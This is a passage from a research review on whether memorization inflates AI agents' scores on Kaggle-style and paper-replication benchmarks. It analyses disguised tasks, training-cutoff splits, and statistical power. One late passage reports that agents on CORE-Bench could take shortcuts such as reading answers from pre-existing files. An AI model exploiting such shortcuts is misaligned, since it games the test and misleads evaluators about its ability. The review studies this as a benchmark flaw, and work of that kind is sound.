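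Taken alone, o1-mini's gap is significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.03. With 12 models, however, chance would produce at least one gap this significant about a quarter of the time. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and o1-mini's gap does not meet the resulting threshold of 0.004. The correction is reasonable, but it does not show that the gap is zero. The upper end of o1-mini's interval is 7.6 points, or 28% of its 26.9% accuracy on the benchmark, the same proportion as for GPT-4o on MLE-bench.

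The two tests target different types of memory. Rephrasing leaves the mathematical problem fully recognizable, so it mainly shows whether a model depends on the exact wording. Chan and colleagues tried to hide what the task was, which is more ambitious and harder to verify. Balunović and colleagues also left out o1 and o3-mini, the two strongest models in their main results, so neither test included the best model available to the researchers.

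### Later models and stronger disguises

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the MLE-bench experiment on a later model, or a version that disguises the competitions' data. Later work on Kaggle agents has used other checks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares an agent's code with public solutions, and *MLE-STAR* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether solutions copied discussion posts. *AgentGA* acknowledges the risk of contamination but does not try to measure it. The evidence from disguised descriptions is therefore limited to a GPT-4o agent with a medal rate of 8.5%, and Chan and colleagues explicitly make no guarantees about future models.

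Repeating the experiment today would be much more informative, because strong agents win many more medals and a drop would be easier to detect. The best entry without a leak warning in the repository kept by Chan and colleagues scores 61.3%. If a quarter of that score came from recognizing competitions, descriptions that made them unrecognizable would lower it by about 15 points. With three runs per condition, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 4.6 points, so the experiment would very probably detect the drop. GPT-4o's 10 runs on rewritten tasks could not reliably detect inflation of the same relative size.

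A stronger disguise would also cover the data. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) disguised a table of healthcare costs by renaming every column, removing two of them, and multiplying each positive cost by a random number close to 1. It then searched the models' responses for the name of the source. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) describes a disguise for chemical data that flips the sign of the target values and rescales them to run from 0 to 100. It also replaces each symbol in the notation for a molecule's structure with an arbitrary character, leaving the pattern of branches and rings intact.

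Much of this would work for champs-scalar-coupling. The files, columns and coupling types could get neutral names, and the rows new numbers. Each molecule could be rotated in space, which leaves the distances between atoms unchanged, provided that the vectors and tensors in the extra files rotate with it. The target values could be multiplied by a constant *c*. The competition's metric is the logarithm of the mean absolute error (MAE), averaged over *T* types of coupling, so the new score would be

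(1/*T*) × [log(*c* × MAE₁) + … + log(*c* × MAE_*T*)] = log *c* + original score.

The grader could subtract log *c* and compare the result with the human leaderboard as before.

Replacing the symbols for carbon and hydrogen with codes would be harder to justify. It would make the competition more difficult to recognize, but it would also prevent the agent from using ordinary chemistry, a skill that carries over to new tasks. *Identity or Evidence?* reports that when the names of genes and diseases were replaced with codes, a model's accuracy at predicting clinical outcomes fell from 78.3% to 53.1%, barely above the 52.1% it would get by always giving the most common answer. The paper cautions that this drop doesn't measure memorization, because the codes removed useful meaning as well as identity. For competitions based on photographs or essays, it may be impossible to disguise the data thoroughly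 without changing the task.

Hiding the meaning of the data may reduce strong agents' performance less when they build their own models. In *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026), agents wrote programs to predict the winners of Japanese horse races from records with disguised names and dates. The best programs still performed well when the team also obscured the schema, the labels describing what each field contains. An audit of 431 runs found no sign that agents were recalling race results. This is encouraging for tests with disguised data, although remembering a race result is different from remembering a winning solution.

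Another approach keeps the familiar names and changes the data. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) includes a version of each dataset that consistently replaces every value with another from the same column. A Kaggle benchmark could similarly keep a competition's original description but remove the quirk that the winners exploited. An agent that relies on memory might then waste time on a trick that no longer works, and the attempt would be visible in its logs.

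Any of these disguises needs a comparison with tasks the model has never seen. Bordt and colleagues included one when they altered memorized tables, and the same design would work for Kaggle if the agent also attempted original and disguised versions of recent competitions, or of competitions without public solutions such as those in ML2B. The effect of recognition would be

(original − disguised, old competitions) − (original − disguised, new competitions).

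If disguising the old competitions lowers the medal rate by 6 points and disguising the new ones lowers it by 4, the disguise itself accounts for 4 points of the drop on the old competitions and recognition for the other 2. This estimate combines four medal rates instead of two, so if all four are equally precise, its standard error is √2 times that of a comparison between two rates. It also assumes that the disguise itself lowers the medal rate equally on old and new tasks, which is more plausible if the two groups are similar in difficulty and type of data.

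## Comparing older Kaggle competitions with ones held after the training cutoff

A time split compares an agent's scores on competitions held before and after its model's training cutoff, the date after which the pretraining data should contain little or nothing. The model can't have memorized a winning solution that didn't exist when its training data was collected. The newer competitions therefore provide the unseen tasks that the familiarity correlation lacked. The agent also reads every description in its original wording, so the test doesn't depend on whether rewording hides a competition's identity.

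### What the comparison assumes

The drawback is that the old and new scores come from different competitions. Let *m* be the inflation on the old competitions, and let *d* be the number of points by which an agent with no memory of any competition would do better on the old ones. Then

old score − new score = *m* + *d*.

The gap equals the inflation only if *d* is zero, meaning that the two groups are equally hard. If the agent scores 10 points higher on the old competitions and they are 10 points easier, there is no inflation. If it scores the same on both but the new ones are 10 points easier, its scores on the old ones are inflated by 10 points even though there is no gap.

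The cutoff also has to separate competitions covered in the training data from those that are not. The end date matters more than the start date because winners usually publish their accounts after a competition ends, but entrants share code and ideas throughout. The training data may therefore include much about a competition that was still open at the cutoff. It may also include very little about one that ended a month earlier, because notebooks, blog posts and copies of them accumulate over years. Both problems shrink the measured gap in scores. Leaving out competitions that ended within a few months of the cutoff would reduce them.

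### Early comparisons

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLAgentBench, a set of tasks that mixed well-known datasets with recent Kaggle challenges. The success rate of its GPT-4 agent ranged from almost 90% on older datasets to as low as 10% on Kaggle challenges that were unavailable during the model's pretraining. On BabyLM, a newer research challenge, the success rate was 0%.

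A later version of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), with 13 tasks and agents based on seven models, reported success rates ranging from 100% on older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges. The wording about dates is more cautious here, with the challenges described as "created potentially after" the model's training. The best agent, which used Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%.

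These figures are the two ends of a range, not averages for old and new tasks, and the ends can be far apart by chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each of 13 tasks and attempted each one eight times, its success rate would usually be at least 75% on its best task and at most 25% on its worst. Chance can't explain a range from 100% to 0%, but differences in difficulty can. An agent succeeds on MLAgentBench by improving on a simple baseline solution by at least 10%, which is much easier if the baseline has an accuracy of 50% than if it has 88%. The older tasks also include CIFAR-10, a collection of small images that appears in many tutorials. A model may do well on it because it learned general skills from those tutorials, and that would not be score inflation.

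Chan and colleagues plotted how often several models won a medal in each MLE-bench competition against the date the competition ended. The models won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, which the researchers describe as often more challenging.

This plot contains almost no unseen competitions. GPT-4o's pretraining data runs to October 2023, and only three of the 75 competitions appear to have ended later. Two are of medium complexity (grading essays and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer), and one is of high complexity (classifying harmful brain activity). At GPT-4o's usual medal rates of 3.2% for medium complexity and 5.6% for high, a single run through all three would win no medals 88% of the time, even if exposure during training had no effect on its scores.

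The timing of the decline doesn't fit memorization well either. Medals become rare after 2022, but GPT-4o's training data covers most of 2023. If memory were the main cause, the drop should come at the cutoff, although competitions from early 2023 may have left little text on the web by the October cutoff. A simpler explanation is that all 22 low-complexity competitions, where GPT-4o won about two thirds of its medals, date from 2022 or earlier. Comparing only medium-complexity competitions across the years would partly correct for this, but GPT-4o won too few medals in them for a useful comparison.

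### Kompete-bench's older and recent sets

*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kompete-bench, a benchmark with separate old and new parts. The older part has 15 of MLE-bench's low-complexity competitions from 2013 to 2022, each with less than 1 GB of data and still open to late submissions on Kaggle. The recent part has 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025. The researchers wanted these to be as new as possible, to reduce the risk that models had trained on them, and small enough to run with little compute.

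KompeteAI's developers tested it against four other agents. KompeteAI looks up ideas in Kaggle notebooks and research papers but is not allowed to retrieve solutions to the competition it is attempting. Each agent had six hours per competition on one GPU and made three attempts. No agent won a medal in any recent competition, so the main score is the percentage of human entrants that the agent beat on Kaggle's leaderboard. Invalid submissions score zero.

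| Agent | Language model | Humans beaten, 15 older competitions | Humans beaten, 11 recent competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 14.0% |
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 10.4% |
| MLE-STAR | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.3% | 7.6% |
| RD-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0% | 6.9% |
| AIDE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% | 3.1% |

AIDE's figure for the older set may be too high, since its published results for the individual competitions average only about 26%.

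KompeteAI's gap of 33.6 points is too large to be due to chance in which competitions each set contains. Its results vary widely between competitions, from 0% to 91% in the older set and from 0% to 38% in the recent one, which gives the gap a standard error of about 8.4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 50 points. Most or all of the gap could still be due to a difference in difficulty between the sets.

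One reason is how the researchers chose the competitions. They describe the older ones as mostly straightforward tasks that don't need complex modelling to do well. The recent ones have large prizes and strong engagement, which attract better competitors. The median number of participants is 1,189 in the older set and 1,688 in the recent set. Five of the older competitions, but none of the recent ones, had fewer than 500 participants.

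Another reason is that the agents compete against people who had only the tools of their time. Suppose a standard image model from a 2025 software library reaches 95% accuracy in two equally hard competitions, one held in 2015 and one in 2025. In 2015, only a fifth of the entrants might have managed that, so the agent beats 80% of them. In 2025, most entrants can use the same library, and the agent beats 30%. The gap is 50 points, although the agent remembers nothing and predicts equally well in both competitions. Kulibaba and colleagues chose recent competitions mainly to remove this advantage. Their recent set is therefore a fairer comparison with humans but a poor control group for the older set.

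The recent competitions are also less suited to the agents' limits on time and hardware. Several involve chatbots or long texts, for which the best solutions probably require training large models, and the agents have only six hours on one GPU. Kulibaba and colleagues add that top teams used synthetic data and external datasets. KompeteAI failed to produce a valid submission in four of the 11 recent competitions, compared with one of the 15 older ones. When it did produce one, it beat an average of 51% of humans in the older set and 22% in the recent set, so these failures account for only about 5 percentage points of the overall gap.

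Models may have seen some of the recent competitions in training. Kulibaba and colleagues selected them by calendar year rather than by any model's cutoff, and a model released in 2025 could have trained on discussions of competitions that ended in 2024. Such exposure would make the gap understate the effect of memory, while the differences in difficulty would make the gap overstate it. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no inflation to a great deal.

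All five agents rank in the same order on both sets. This may be weak evidence that memorization doesn't distort comparisons between agents, because four of them use the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it memorized the older competitions, all four could benefit about equally and keep their order.

The absence of medals adds little evidence, because an agent with a 13% chance of a medal in each competition would win none about a fifth of the time if it attempted 11 competitions once each.

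### Rebuilt test sets and real leaderboards

Kulibaba and colleagues also found that agents won more medals on MLE-bench's version of the 15 older competitions than on Kaggle itself. MLE-bench grades most of them on slices of the original training data instead of Kaggle's own test sets. The researchers ran each system once and counted medals under both methods:

| Agent and model | Medals on MLE-bench's test sets | Medals on the real leaderboards | Competitions with a medal on both |
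|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 of 15 (20%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 of 15 (27%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 15 (20%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 1 |

No single row is convincing on its own. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in three competitions only on MLE-bench's test sets and in one only on the real leaderboard. If both methods were equally likely to award a medal, a split at least that uneven would occur 63% of the time. All six rows differ in the same direction, but they share the same 15 competitions, so they aren't six independent tests. It is also notable that none of AIDE's three medals on MLE-bench's test sets came in a competition where it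 earned a real one.

If the difference is real, it biases the grading and can raise a score even when the model has memorized nothing. The original test data may come from a later period or a different source than the training data, whereas a test set split from the training data resembles the rest of it. Chan and colleagues tried to guard against such differences by checking that Kaggle's sample submission scored similarly on both test sets. But a sample submission often contains the same placeholder value in every row, so this check may not reveal that one set is easier for a trained model.

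A smaller test set can also give a medal to a model that would narrowly miss one on the full set. The original leaf-classification competition has 594 test items, and MLE-bench's version has 99. Bronze requires a log loss, a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes, of no more than 0.01526. Suppose that a model gets one leaf in 300 wrong, that each mistake adds 5 to the total penalty before averaging, and that correct answers add nothing. On 99 leaves, a single mistake gives a loss of 0.051, which is too high for a medal, but the model has a 72% chance of making no mistakes. On all 594 leaves, it can still win a medal with one mistake but not with two, and its chance of making at most one is 41%. The extra noise from a smaller set would hurt a model that is safely above the cut-off, but most agents are below it.

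Exposure could also contribute through models that an agent downloads. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CoMind*, a paper on another Kaggle agent, warn that someone may have trained a public model on MLE-bench's test items. An agent that downloads such a model gains an advantage it would not have on Kaggle's hidden test set, even if the agent's own language model has never seen the competition. Li and colleagues therefore barred their agent from using public datasets in the MLE-bench runs.

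Grading bias would also distort a comparison that used MLE-bench's test sets for old competitions and Kaggle's leaderboards for new ones, because the higher scores on the old competitions would look like memorization. Kompete-bench avoids this by grading both old and new competitions on Kaggle.

### Live and private competitions

Competitions that are still running provide the best assurance that a model hasn't memorized the winning solution. Li and colleagues entered their agent, CoMind, in eight of them, using a version of OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025. CoMind reads the code and posts that other entrants share during a competition, so the test rules out memory of the final solutions but not outside help. The last column shows the medal that each rank would earn under MLE-bench's rules:

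| Competition | Rank | Teams | Equivalent medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |
| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |

In the eight newer competitions, CoMind beat an average of 92.6% of human entrants, and its rank in each would earn a medal. Its medal rate on MLE-bench's 75 past competitions was 36%, so a simple comparison of older and newer competitions would show inflation of minus 64 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since eight medals in eight attempts give a 95% interval for the underlying medal rate that starts at 63%.

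The more likely explanation is that the live competitions were easier to do well in. The rankings come from live leaderboards, so entrants can still overtake the agent before the deadline. Some of the eight competitions were small, including two with fewer than 70 teams. One was from Kaggle's Playground series, which is meant for practice. KompeteAI beat 14% of humans in its recent competitions and CoMind beat 92.6%, so the choice of competitions and the agent's access to other people's work may matter far more than the date.

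CoMind's results are evidence that Kaggle agents don't succeed only by recalling old solutions. But the results can't show how much memorization inflated CoMind's 36% medal rate on past competitions, because nobody knows how an agent that hadn't memorized old solutions would have scored on them.

In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2025) also tested their agent on two competitions outside MLE-bench, OAG and BELKA. They reported the percentage of humans it beat on MLE-bench but used the competitions' own metrics for OAG and BELKA, so the results can't be compared.

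ML2B, the multilingual benchmark by Trofimova and colleagues, separates competitions by whether solutions are public. Ten of its 35 competitions are "private", meaning they have finished but have no public solution code or forum discussions, and search engines index little about them. University courses and small organizations ran them, and nine of the ten date from 2024 or 2025. A model has little to memorize from such competitions, so even an old one can serve as an unseen test. However, a model may have seen similar data or solutions elsewhere, since the tasks include predicting income, flat prices and beer quality.

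The researchers ran three language models on all ten private competitions and five public ones, but the main results combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the models did better where solutions were public.

Trofimova and colleagues ran AutoGluon on the benchmark's tasks, and its results could serve as a measure of difficulty. AutoGluon builds machine learning models automatically, without using a language model's memory of Kaggle. If an agent's error averaged 80% of AutoGluon's on public competitions and 95% on private ones, the agent would have a larger advantage where solutions were public, and memory would be one possible reason.

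Their other baseline is less suitable for this comparison because they developed it with help from Gemini 3 Pro, which may have memorized the public competitions. Even with AutoGluon, the comparison would be imprecise because it would cover only eight private competitions and five public ones. AutoGluon ran out of GPU memory on two other private competitions.

### Two models on the same competitions

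A better design would run two models with different cutoffs on the same competitions. Suppose that model A's cutoff is December 2024 and model B's is December 2025. Both run in the same scaffold, with the same hardware and time limit, on three groups of competitions. The medal rates below are invented:

| When the competitions ended | Model A | Model B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both cutoffs | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
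| Between the two cutoffs | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| After both cutoffs | 25% | 33% | 8 points |

An ordinary time split on model B would show a gap of 25 points (58% versus 33%). Most of that gap comes from differences in difficulty, because model A, which has seen none of the 2025 competitions, also does much better on the oldest competitions than on those from 2025.

Comparing the two models on the same competitions cancels the difficulty of each group. Model B is 8 points better when both models could have seen the competitions, and also when neither could. This is its advantage in general ability. In the middle group, which only model B could have seen, its lead is 14 points. The estimated inflation is

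(44 − 30) − (33 − 25) = 14 − 8 = 6 points.

The calculation assumes that, without exposure, model B would also have led by 8 points in the middle group. This assumption is more plausible if both models come from the same developer and differ little apart from their cutoffs. It could still fail if, for example, model B's training data covers software released in 2025 that is especially useful for that year's competitions. Comparison groups on both sides help detect such problems. If model B led by 3 points on the oldest competitions and 13 on the newest, there would be no stable advantage to subtract.

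The result would also apply only to recent exposure. Material about competitions in the middle group had at most a year to enter model B's training data, whereas material about some MLE-bench competitions has had more than a decade, so the inflation on those could be larger.

Precision is the main practical obstacle. Suppose that the difference between the two models' medal rates varies from one competition to another with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 40 competitions in each group, and the oldest and newest groups combined as the control, the estimate has a standard error of

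30 × √(1/40 + 1/80) ≈ 5.8 points.

The design would have an 80% chance of detecting inflation of about 16 points, but it would usually miss the 6-point inflation in the example. Detecting 6 points with the same reliability would take about 290 competitions per group. Scoring agents by the percentage of humans they beat could reduce that number, since this score also counts improvements that don't reach a medal cut-off.

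Stronger agents make this comparison more practical than it was in 2024, when GPT-4o often failed to submit a valid file. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports valid submissions in 96.89% of MLE-bench tasks and a medal rate of 43.56%. With fewer failed runs and more medals, an effect of memorization on scores would be easier to detect.

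## Comparing papers published before and after the training cutoff

A time split also works for replication benchmarks, with published papers in place of Kaggle competitions. It avoids one problem with the Kaggle comparison, because the finding an agent has to reproduce doesn't depend on human entrants' skill or tools. Dating the tasks is harder, since a paper may circulate as a preprint for a year before a conference publishes it.

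### What there is to remember about a paper

An agent might remember a paper's finding, its method or the authors' code. Which of these would raise its score depends on what the benchmark already provides.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent the most material. Its tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code, data and README file. It must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a network's test accuracy after epoch 10. Remembering the method or the code adds almost nothing. To answer from memory, the agent would have to remember the number itself, and every task includes at least one question too open-ended to guess.

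PaperBench provides the paper, so a model would gain most from remembering the authors' code. But Starace and colleagues note that this code often doesn't replicate the whole paper and lacks the script that PaperBench requires, so even perfect recall would not earn full marks. Recall would help most in PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades the code without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this variant and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold.

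Recalled code could help a model more on *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025), which has 100 tasks from 36 papers on language processing. The model receives a paper's description of an algorithm and the surrounding code from the paper's repository. It must write one function that passes ten test cases. The original function is public, so a model that remembers it could copy it.

Remembering a paper's finding matters only if the benchmark withholds that finding, and even then a correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) uses 25 biomedical studies published after the stated cutoffs of all eight models tested. Without data or tools, the models matched the published result in 24% to 51% of the tasks. In an earlier screening step, GPT-6 Sol saw only the research questions of 2,131 new papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings,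 yet it predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those that were not null. A model can therefore do well on an old paper by guessing sensibly, so a comparison with new papers is needed to tell guessing from memory.

### FIRE-Bench: rediscovering a finding

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) compares papers published before and after the training cutoff. Its core benchmark has 30 tasks, each based on a paper about the behaviour of language models. The agent receives a research question, the datasets and the evaluation criteria, but not the paper's experimental design or conclusion. It has to design and run an experiment, then write a conclusion. In one task, the agent investigates how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. The published answer is a U-shape, with the best accuracy when the information comes at the start or the end.

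A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and checks which ones match. Precision *P* is the share of the agent's claims that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the published claims that the agent found. The score combines the two:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If three of an agent's five claims are correct and it recovers half of the published claims, its *F*₁ is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7.

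Wang and colleagues argue that the format limits how much memorization helps, because an agent that has seen the paper must still write working code and draw its conclusion from the output. This probably prevents simple recitation, but knowing the answer would still help an agent choose an experiment that reveals it and interpret a noisy result. The agents made most of their errors in planning the research and forming conclusions, where such knowledge would be most useful.

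To test for inflation, the researchers ran two models in the OpenHands scaffold and compared each model's scores on papers published before and after its training cutoff. The cutoff is 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for gpt-5. Since older papers might be easier, the researchers also rated each task from 1 to 3 on how much it must be broken into sub-questions, how carefully the experiment must control for other causes, and how complex the analysis is. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. They assigned these labels without using the agents' scores.

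| Model | Difficulty | *F*₁ before cutoff (tasks) | *F*₁ after cutoff (tasks) | Before − after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 ± 1.9 (2) | 42.1 ± 21.4 (5) | 16.8 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 ± 9.0 (5) | 33.6 ± 16.8 (8) | −1.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 ± 4.6 (2) | 24.8 ± 8.8 (8) | −9.4 |
| gpt-5 | Easy | 62.3 ± 17.3 (6) | 61.6 ± 0.0 (1) | 0.7 |
| gpt-5 | Medium | 44.5 ± 15.1 (7) | 23.1 ± 23.8 (6) | 21.4 |
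| gpt-5 | Hard | 22.6 ± 14.8 (5) | 31.0 ± 4.4 (5) | −8.4 |

Models did not score consistently higher on papers published before the training cutoff than on later ones, so the comparison shows no strong sign of contamination. It doesn't rule out contamination, because the cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained, and there are few tasks in each group.

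### Correcting for difficulty

Without the split by difficulty, the results for gpt-5 would look like inflation. Its average over all 18 older tasks is

(6 × 62.3 + 7 × 44.5 + 5 × 22.6) / 18 = 44.4,

and its average over the 12 newer ones is 29.6, a gap of 14.8 points. But a third of the older tasks are easy, compared with only one of the 12 newer ones. To remove this difference, both periods can be given the same mix of difficulties. Using the mix of the benchmark as a whole (7 easy, 13 medium and 10 hard tasks), the adjusted gap is

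(7 × 0.7 + 13 × 21.4 − 10 × 8.4) / 30 = 6.6 points.

Difficulty therefore accounted for more than half of the raw gap. For o4-mini, the same calculation reduces the gap from 2.0 points to 0.1.

The choice of weights affects the result when the gaps differ this much. If each difficulty level counts for a third, the gap is 4.6 points for gpt-5 and 1.9 for o4-mini. Neither choice is more correct, and the difference between their results is small compared with the statistical uncertainty.

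### How much the comparison could miss

The ± values in the table show how much scores vary across the tasks in a group, and are not margins of error. For example, o4-mini's scores on the five older medium tasks are 18.5, 25.7, 32.5, 40.7 and 42.3, which have a mean of 31.9 and a standard deviation of 9.0. The value for gpt-5's newer easy tasks is ± 0.0 because there is only one such task, and its score is the least certain figure in the table.

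Dividing a ± value by √(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of tasks, gives the standard error of the group's average. For gpt-5's medium tasks, the standard errors are 6.2 and 10.6, so the gap of 21.4 points has a standard error of 12.3. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 50 points. This is the largest gap in gpt-5's results, yet the interval includes both no effect and an effect large enough to account for its entire score on older medium tasks.

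Combining the difficulty levels makes the estimates somewhat more precise. If scores vary equally within every group, gpt-5's adjusted gap of 6.6 points has a standard error of 7.4 and a 95% interval from about −9 to 22. The interval for o4-mini is −13 to 13. For gpt-5, the true gap would have to be about 21 points to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, which is more than half its average benchmark score of 37.9.

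Memorization would inflate the overall score by less than the gap between older and newer tasks, because it would affect only the 18 older tasks out of 30. A gap of 6.6 points would add 4 points to the benchmark average. The upper limit of 22 points would add 13, about a third of gpt-5's score.

Looking for a consistent pattern across difficulty levels isn't a sensitive test either. Wang and colleagues reason that strong contamination should produce higher scores on older papers at every level. But if memory raised gpt-5's scores on older papers by 10 points at each level, all three gaps would be positive only about 47% of the time, given this many tasks and this much variation. A mixed pattern would often appear even with substantial inflation.

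### Checking the result against the scores for each task

The paper also lists every agent's score on each task, so some of its results can be checked. The researchers cite gpt-5's higher score on newer hard tasks as evidence against contamination. Their main comparison gives an average of 31.0 for five such tasks, but the task list has six, with an average of 22.5. The main comparison seems to have counted one of the six, on prompts that trigger hallucinations, as medium, but leaving it out only raises the average to 25.7. The older hard tasks average 21.9, so gpt-5 did about equally well on older and newer hard tasks.

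A more informative check uses Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, which ran gpt-5 at medium reasoning effort on the same 30 tasks. The researchers didn't include Codex in their contamination analysis. If gpt-5's memory of older papers raised its scores in OpenHands, it should have done so in Codex too. The averages below come from the scores and difficulty labels for individual tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks before / after | OpenHands, before | OpenHands, after | Codex, before | Codex, after |
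|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 / 1 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 72.7 |
| Medium | 7 / 5 | 44.3 | 29.8 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Hard | 5 / 6 | 21.9 | 22.5 | 16.8 | 24.4 |

In Codex, gpt-5 scored higher on the newer papers at every level. The adjusted gap (older minus newer) is −8.3 points, compared with 5.6 in OpenHands. gpt-5 may rely on memory to different degrees in the two scaffolds, but that alone wouldn't explain a negative gap. Memory can't have lowered the scores on older papers by 8 points, so differences of this size probably arise by chance or from the choice of tasks. The 5.6-point gap in OpenHands is therefore much less convincing as evidence of inflation.

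The result for o4-mini is less reassuring because it depends on how one dates the papers. Matching the group averages to individual tasks shows that three papers from the July 2024 ICML conference count as newer than o4-mini's June cutoff. They cover snowballing hallucinations, the order of premises, and whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. ICML papers have usually been online as preprints for months before the conference, so o4-mini could well have trained on these three. It also did well on them, scoring 58.0, 72.5 and 41.4.

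Moving these three papers to the older group raises o4-mini's adjusted gap from 0.7 points, as calculated from the individual scores, to 9.1 (95% interval about −1 to 20). o4-mini's near-zero gap therefore depends on the dates of a few papers. The larger gap doesn't establish inflation, since the correction was made after seeing the data and other papers may also be misdated.

Because both models ran in OpenHands, the two-model comparison used for Kaggle also works here. On the nine papers that the researchers place between the two cutoffs, gpt-5 leads o4-mini by an average of 6.4 points. On the other 21 papers, which either both models or neither could have seen, it leads by 5.9. The difference, about half a point, is the estimated effect of exposure, with a 95% interval of roughly −15 to 16. The three ICML papers are among the nine, so that group is not clean.

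### The 40-task version

Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten more tasks, half on computer vision and half on how neural networks learn. They report the same overall pattern. They don't state the number of tasks in each group, but the individual scores reproduce all 12 averages with the following numbers:

| Model | Difficulty | *F*₁ before cutoff (tasks) | *F*₁ after cutoff (tasks) |
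|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 64.6 (3) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 28.7 (7) | 33.7 (9) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 12.2 (5) | 20.1 (11) |
| gpt-5 | Easy | 61.8 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| gpt-5 | Medium | 38.6 (9) | 31.7 (6) |
| gpt-5 | Hard | 18.2 (9) | 22.5 (6) |

With the same mix of difficulties in both periods, the gap is −0.6 points for o4-mini and 1.1 points for gpt-5. The extra tasks remove most of gpt-5's remaining gap, but they add less evidence than their number suggests because most come from older papers and gpt-5 still has only one easy task from a newer paper.

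The task counts for gpt-5 add up to 37, not 40. The averages match only if we leave out three tasks on which gpt-5 scored zero, apparently because it ran out of time. Leaving them out is defensible, since a timeout is weak evidence about memorization. But two of the three papers date from 2020 and 2022, so they clearly belong to the older group, and counting those two as zeros would lower the average for older easy tasks from 61.8 to 53.0 and make the adjusted gap slightly negative.

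FIRE-Bench therefore provides no good evidence of inflation. Its results make a very large effect on gpt-5's score unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect of 5 or 10 points. It would be useful to also run each task without tools, as Li and colleagues did with their biomedical studies. If gpt-5 could state the findings of older papers much more often than those of equally predictable newer ones, that would show it had memorized some of them. Researchers would still need to test whether this memorization affects its score when it can run experiments.

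### Benchmarks that rely on publication dates

Most replication benchmarks don't compare results on papers published before and after the training cutoff. *SciReplicate-Bench* uses papers from 2024 to reduce the risk of leakage, and PaperBench uses recent papers for the same reason. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how much memorization inflates scores, and it stops working once models with later cutoffs appear. PaperBench's papers all come from ICML in July 2024. The eight models in BioStudyBench have stated cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, so all of them could have trained on those papers and their code.

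Splitting PaperBench by date would require a second set of papers from a later conference, and each paper's marking rubric takes weeks to write. The comparison would still be imprecise. If an agent's scores vary between papers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference in mean score between 20 old papers and 20 new ones has a standard error of 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 6.3 points. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 18 points, which is almost as large as the best agent's original score of 21.0%.

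CORE-Bench doesn't include a test for inflation from memory either. Siegel and colleagues mention contamination only to say that regular task updates could reduce it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found a different source of undeserved points on the benchmark. They read the logs of strong agents and identified 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that was there before the agent ran anything. A model could use these shortcuts without any memory of the paper.

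The team corrected the benchmark and built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. Twelve versions of the Codex agent average 94.0% on the corrected benchmark and 90.8% on the second set. This suggests that the agents' ability carries over to other fields. The comparison doesn't test for memorization, because the two sets differ in field but not in date. The team wrote the first pool of tasks for the second set at the same time as the original benchmark. Scores this close to 100% would also leave little room for memorization to raise them.

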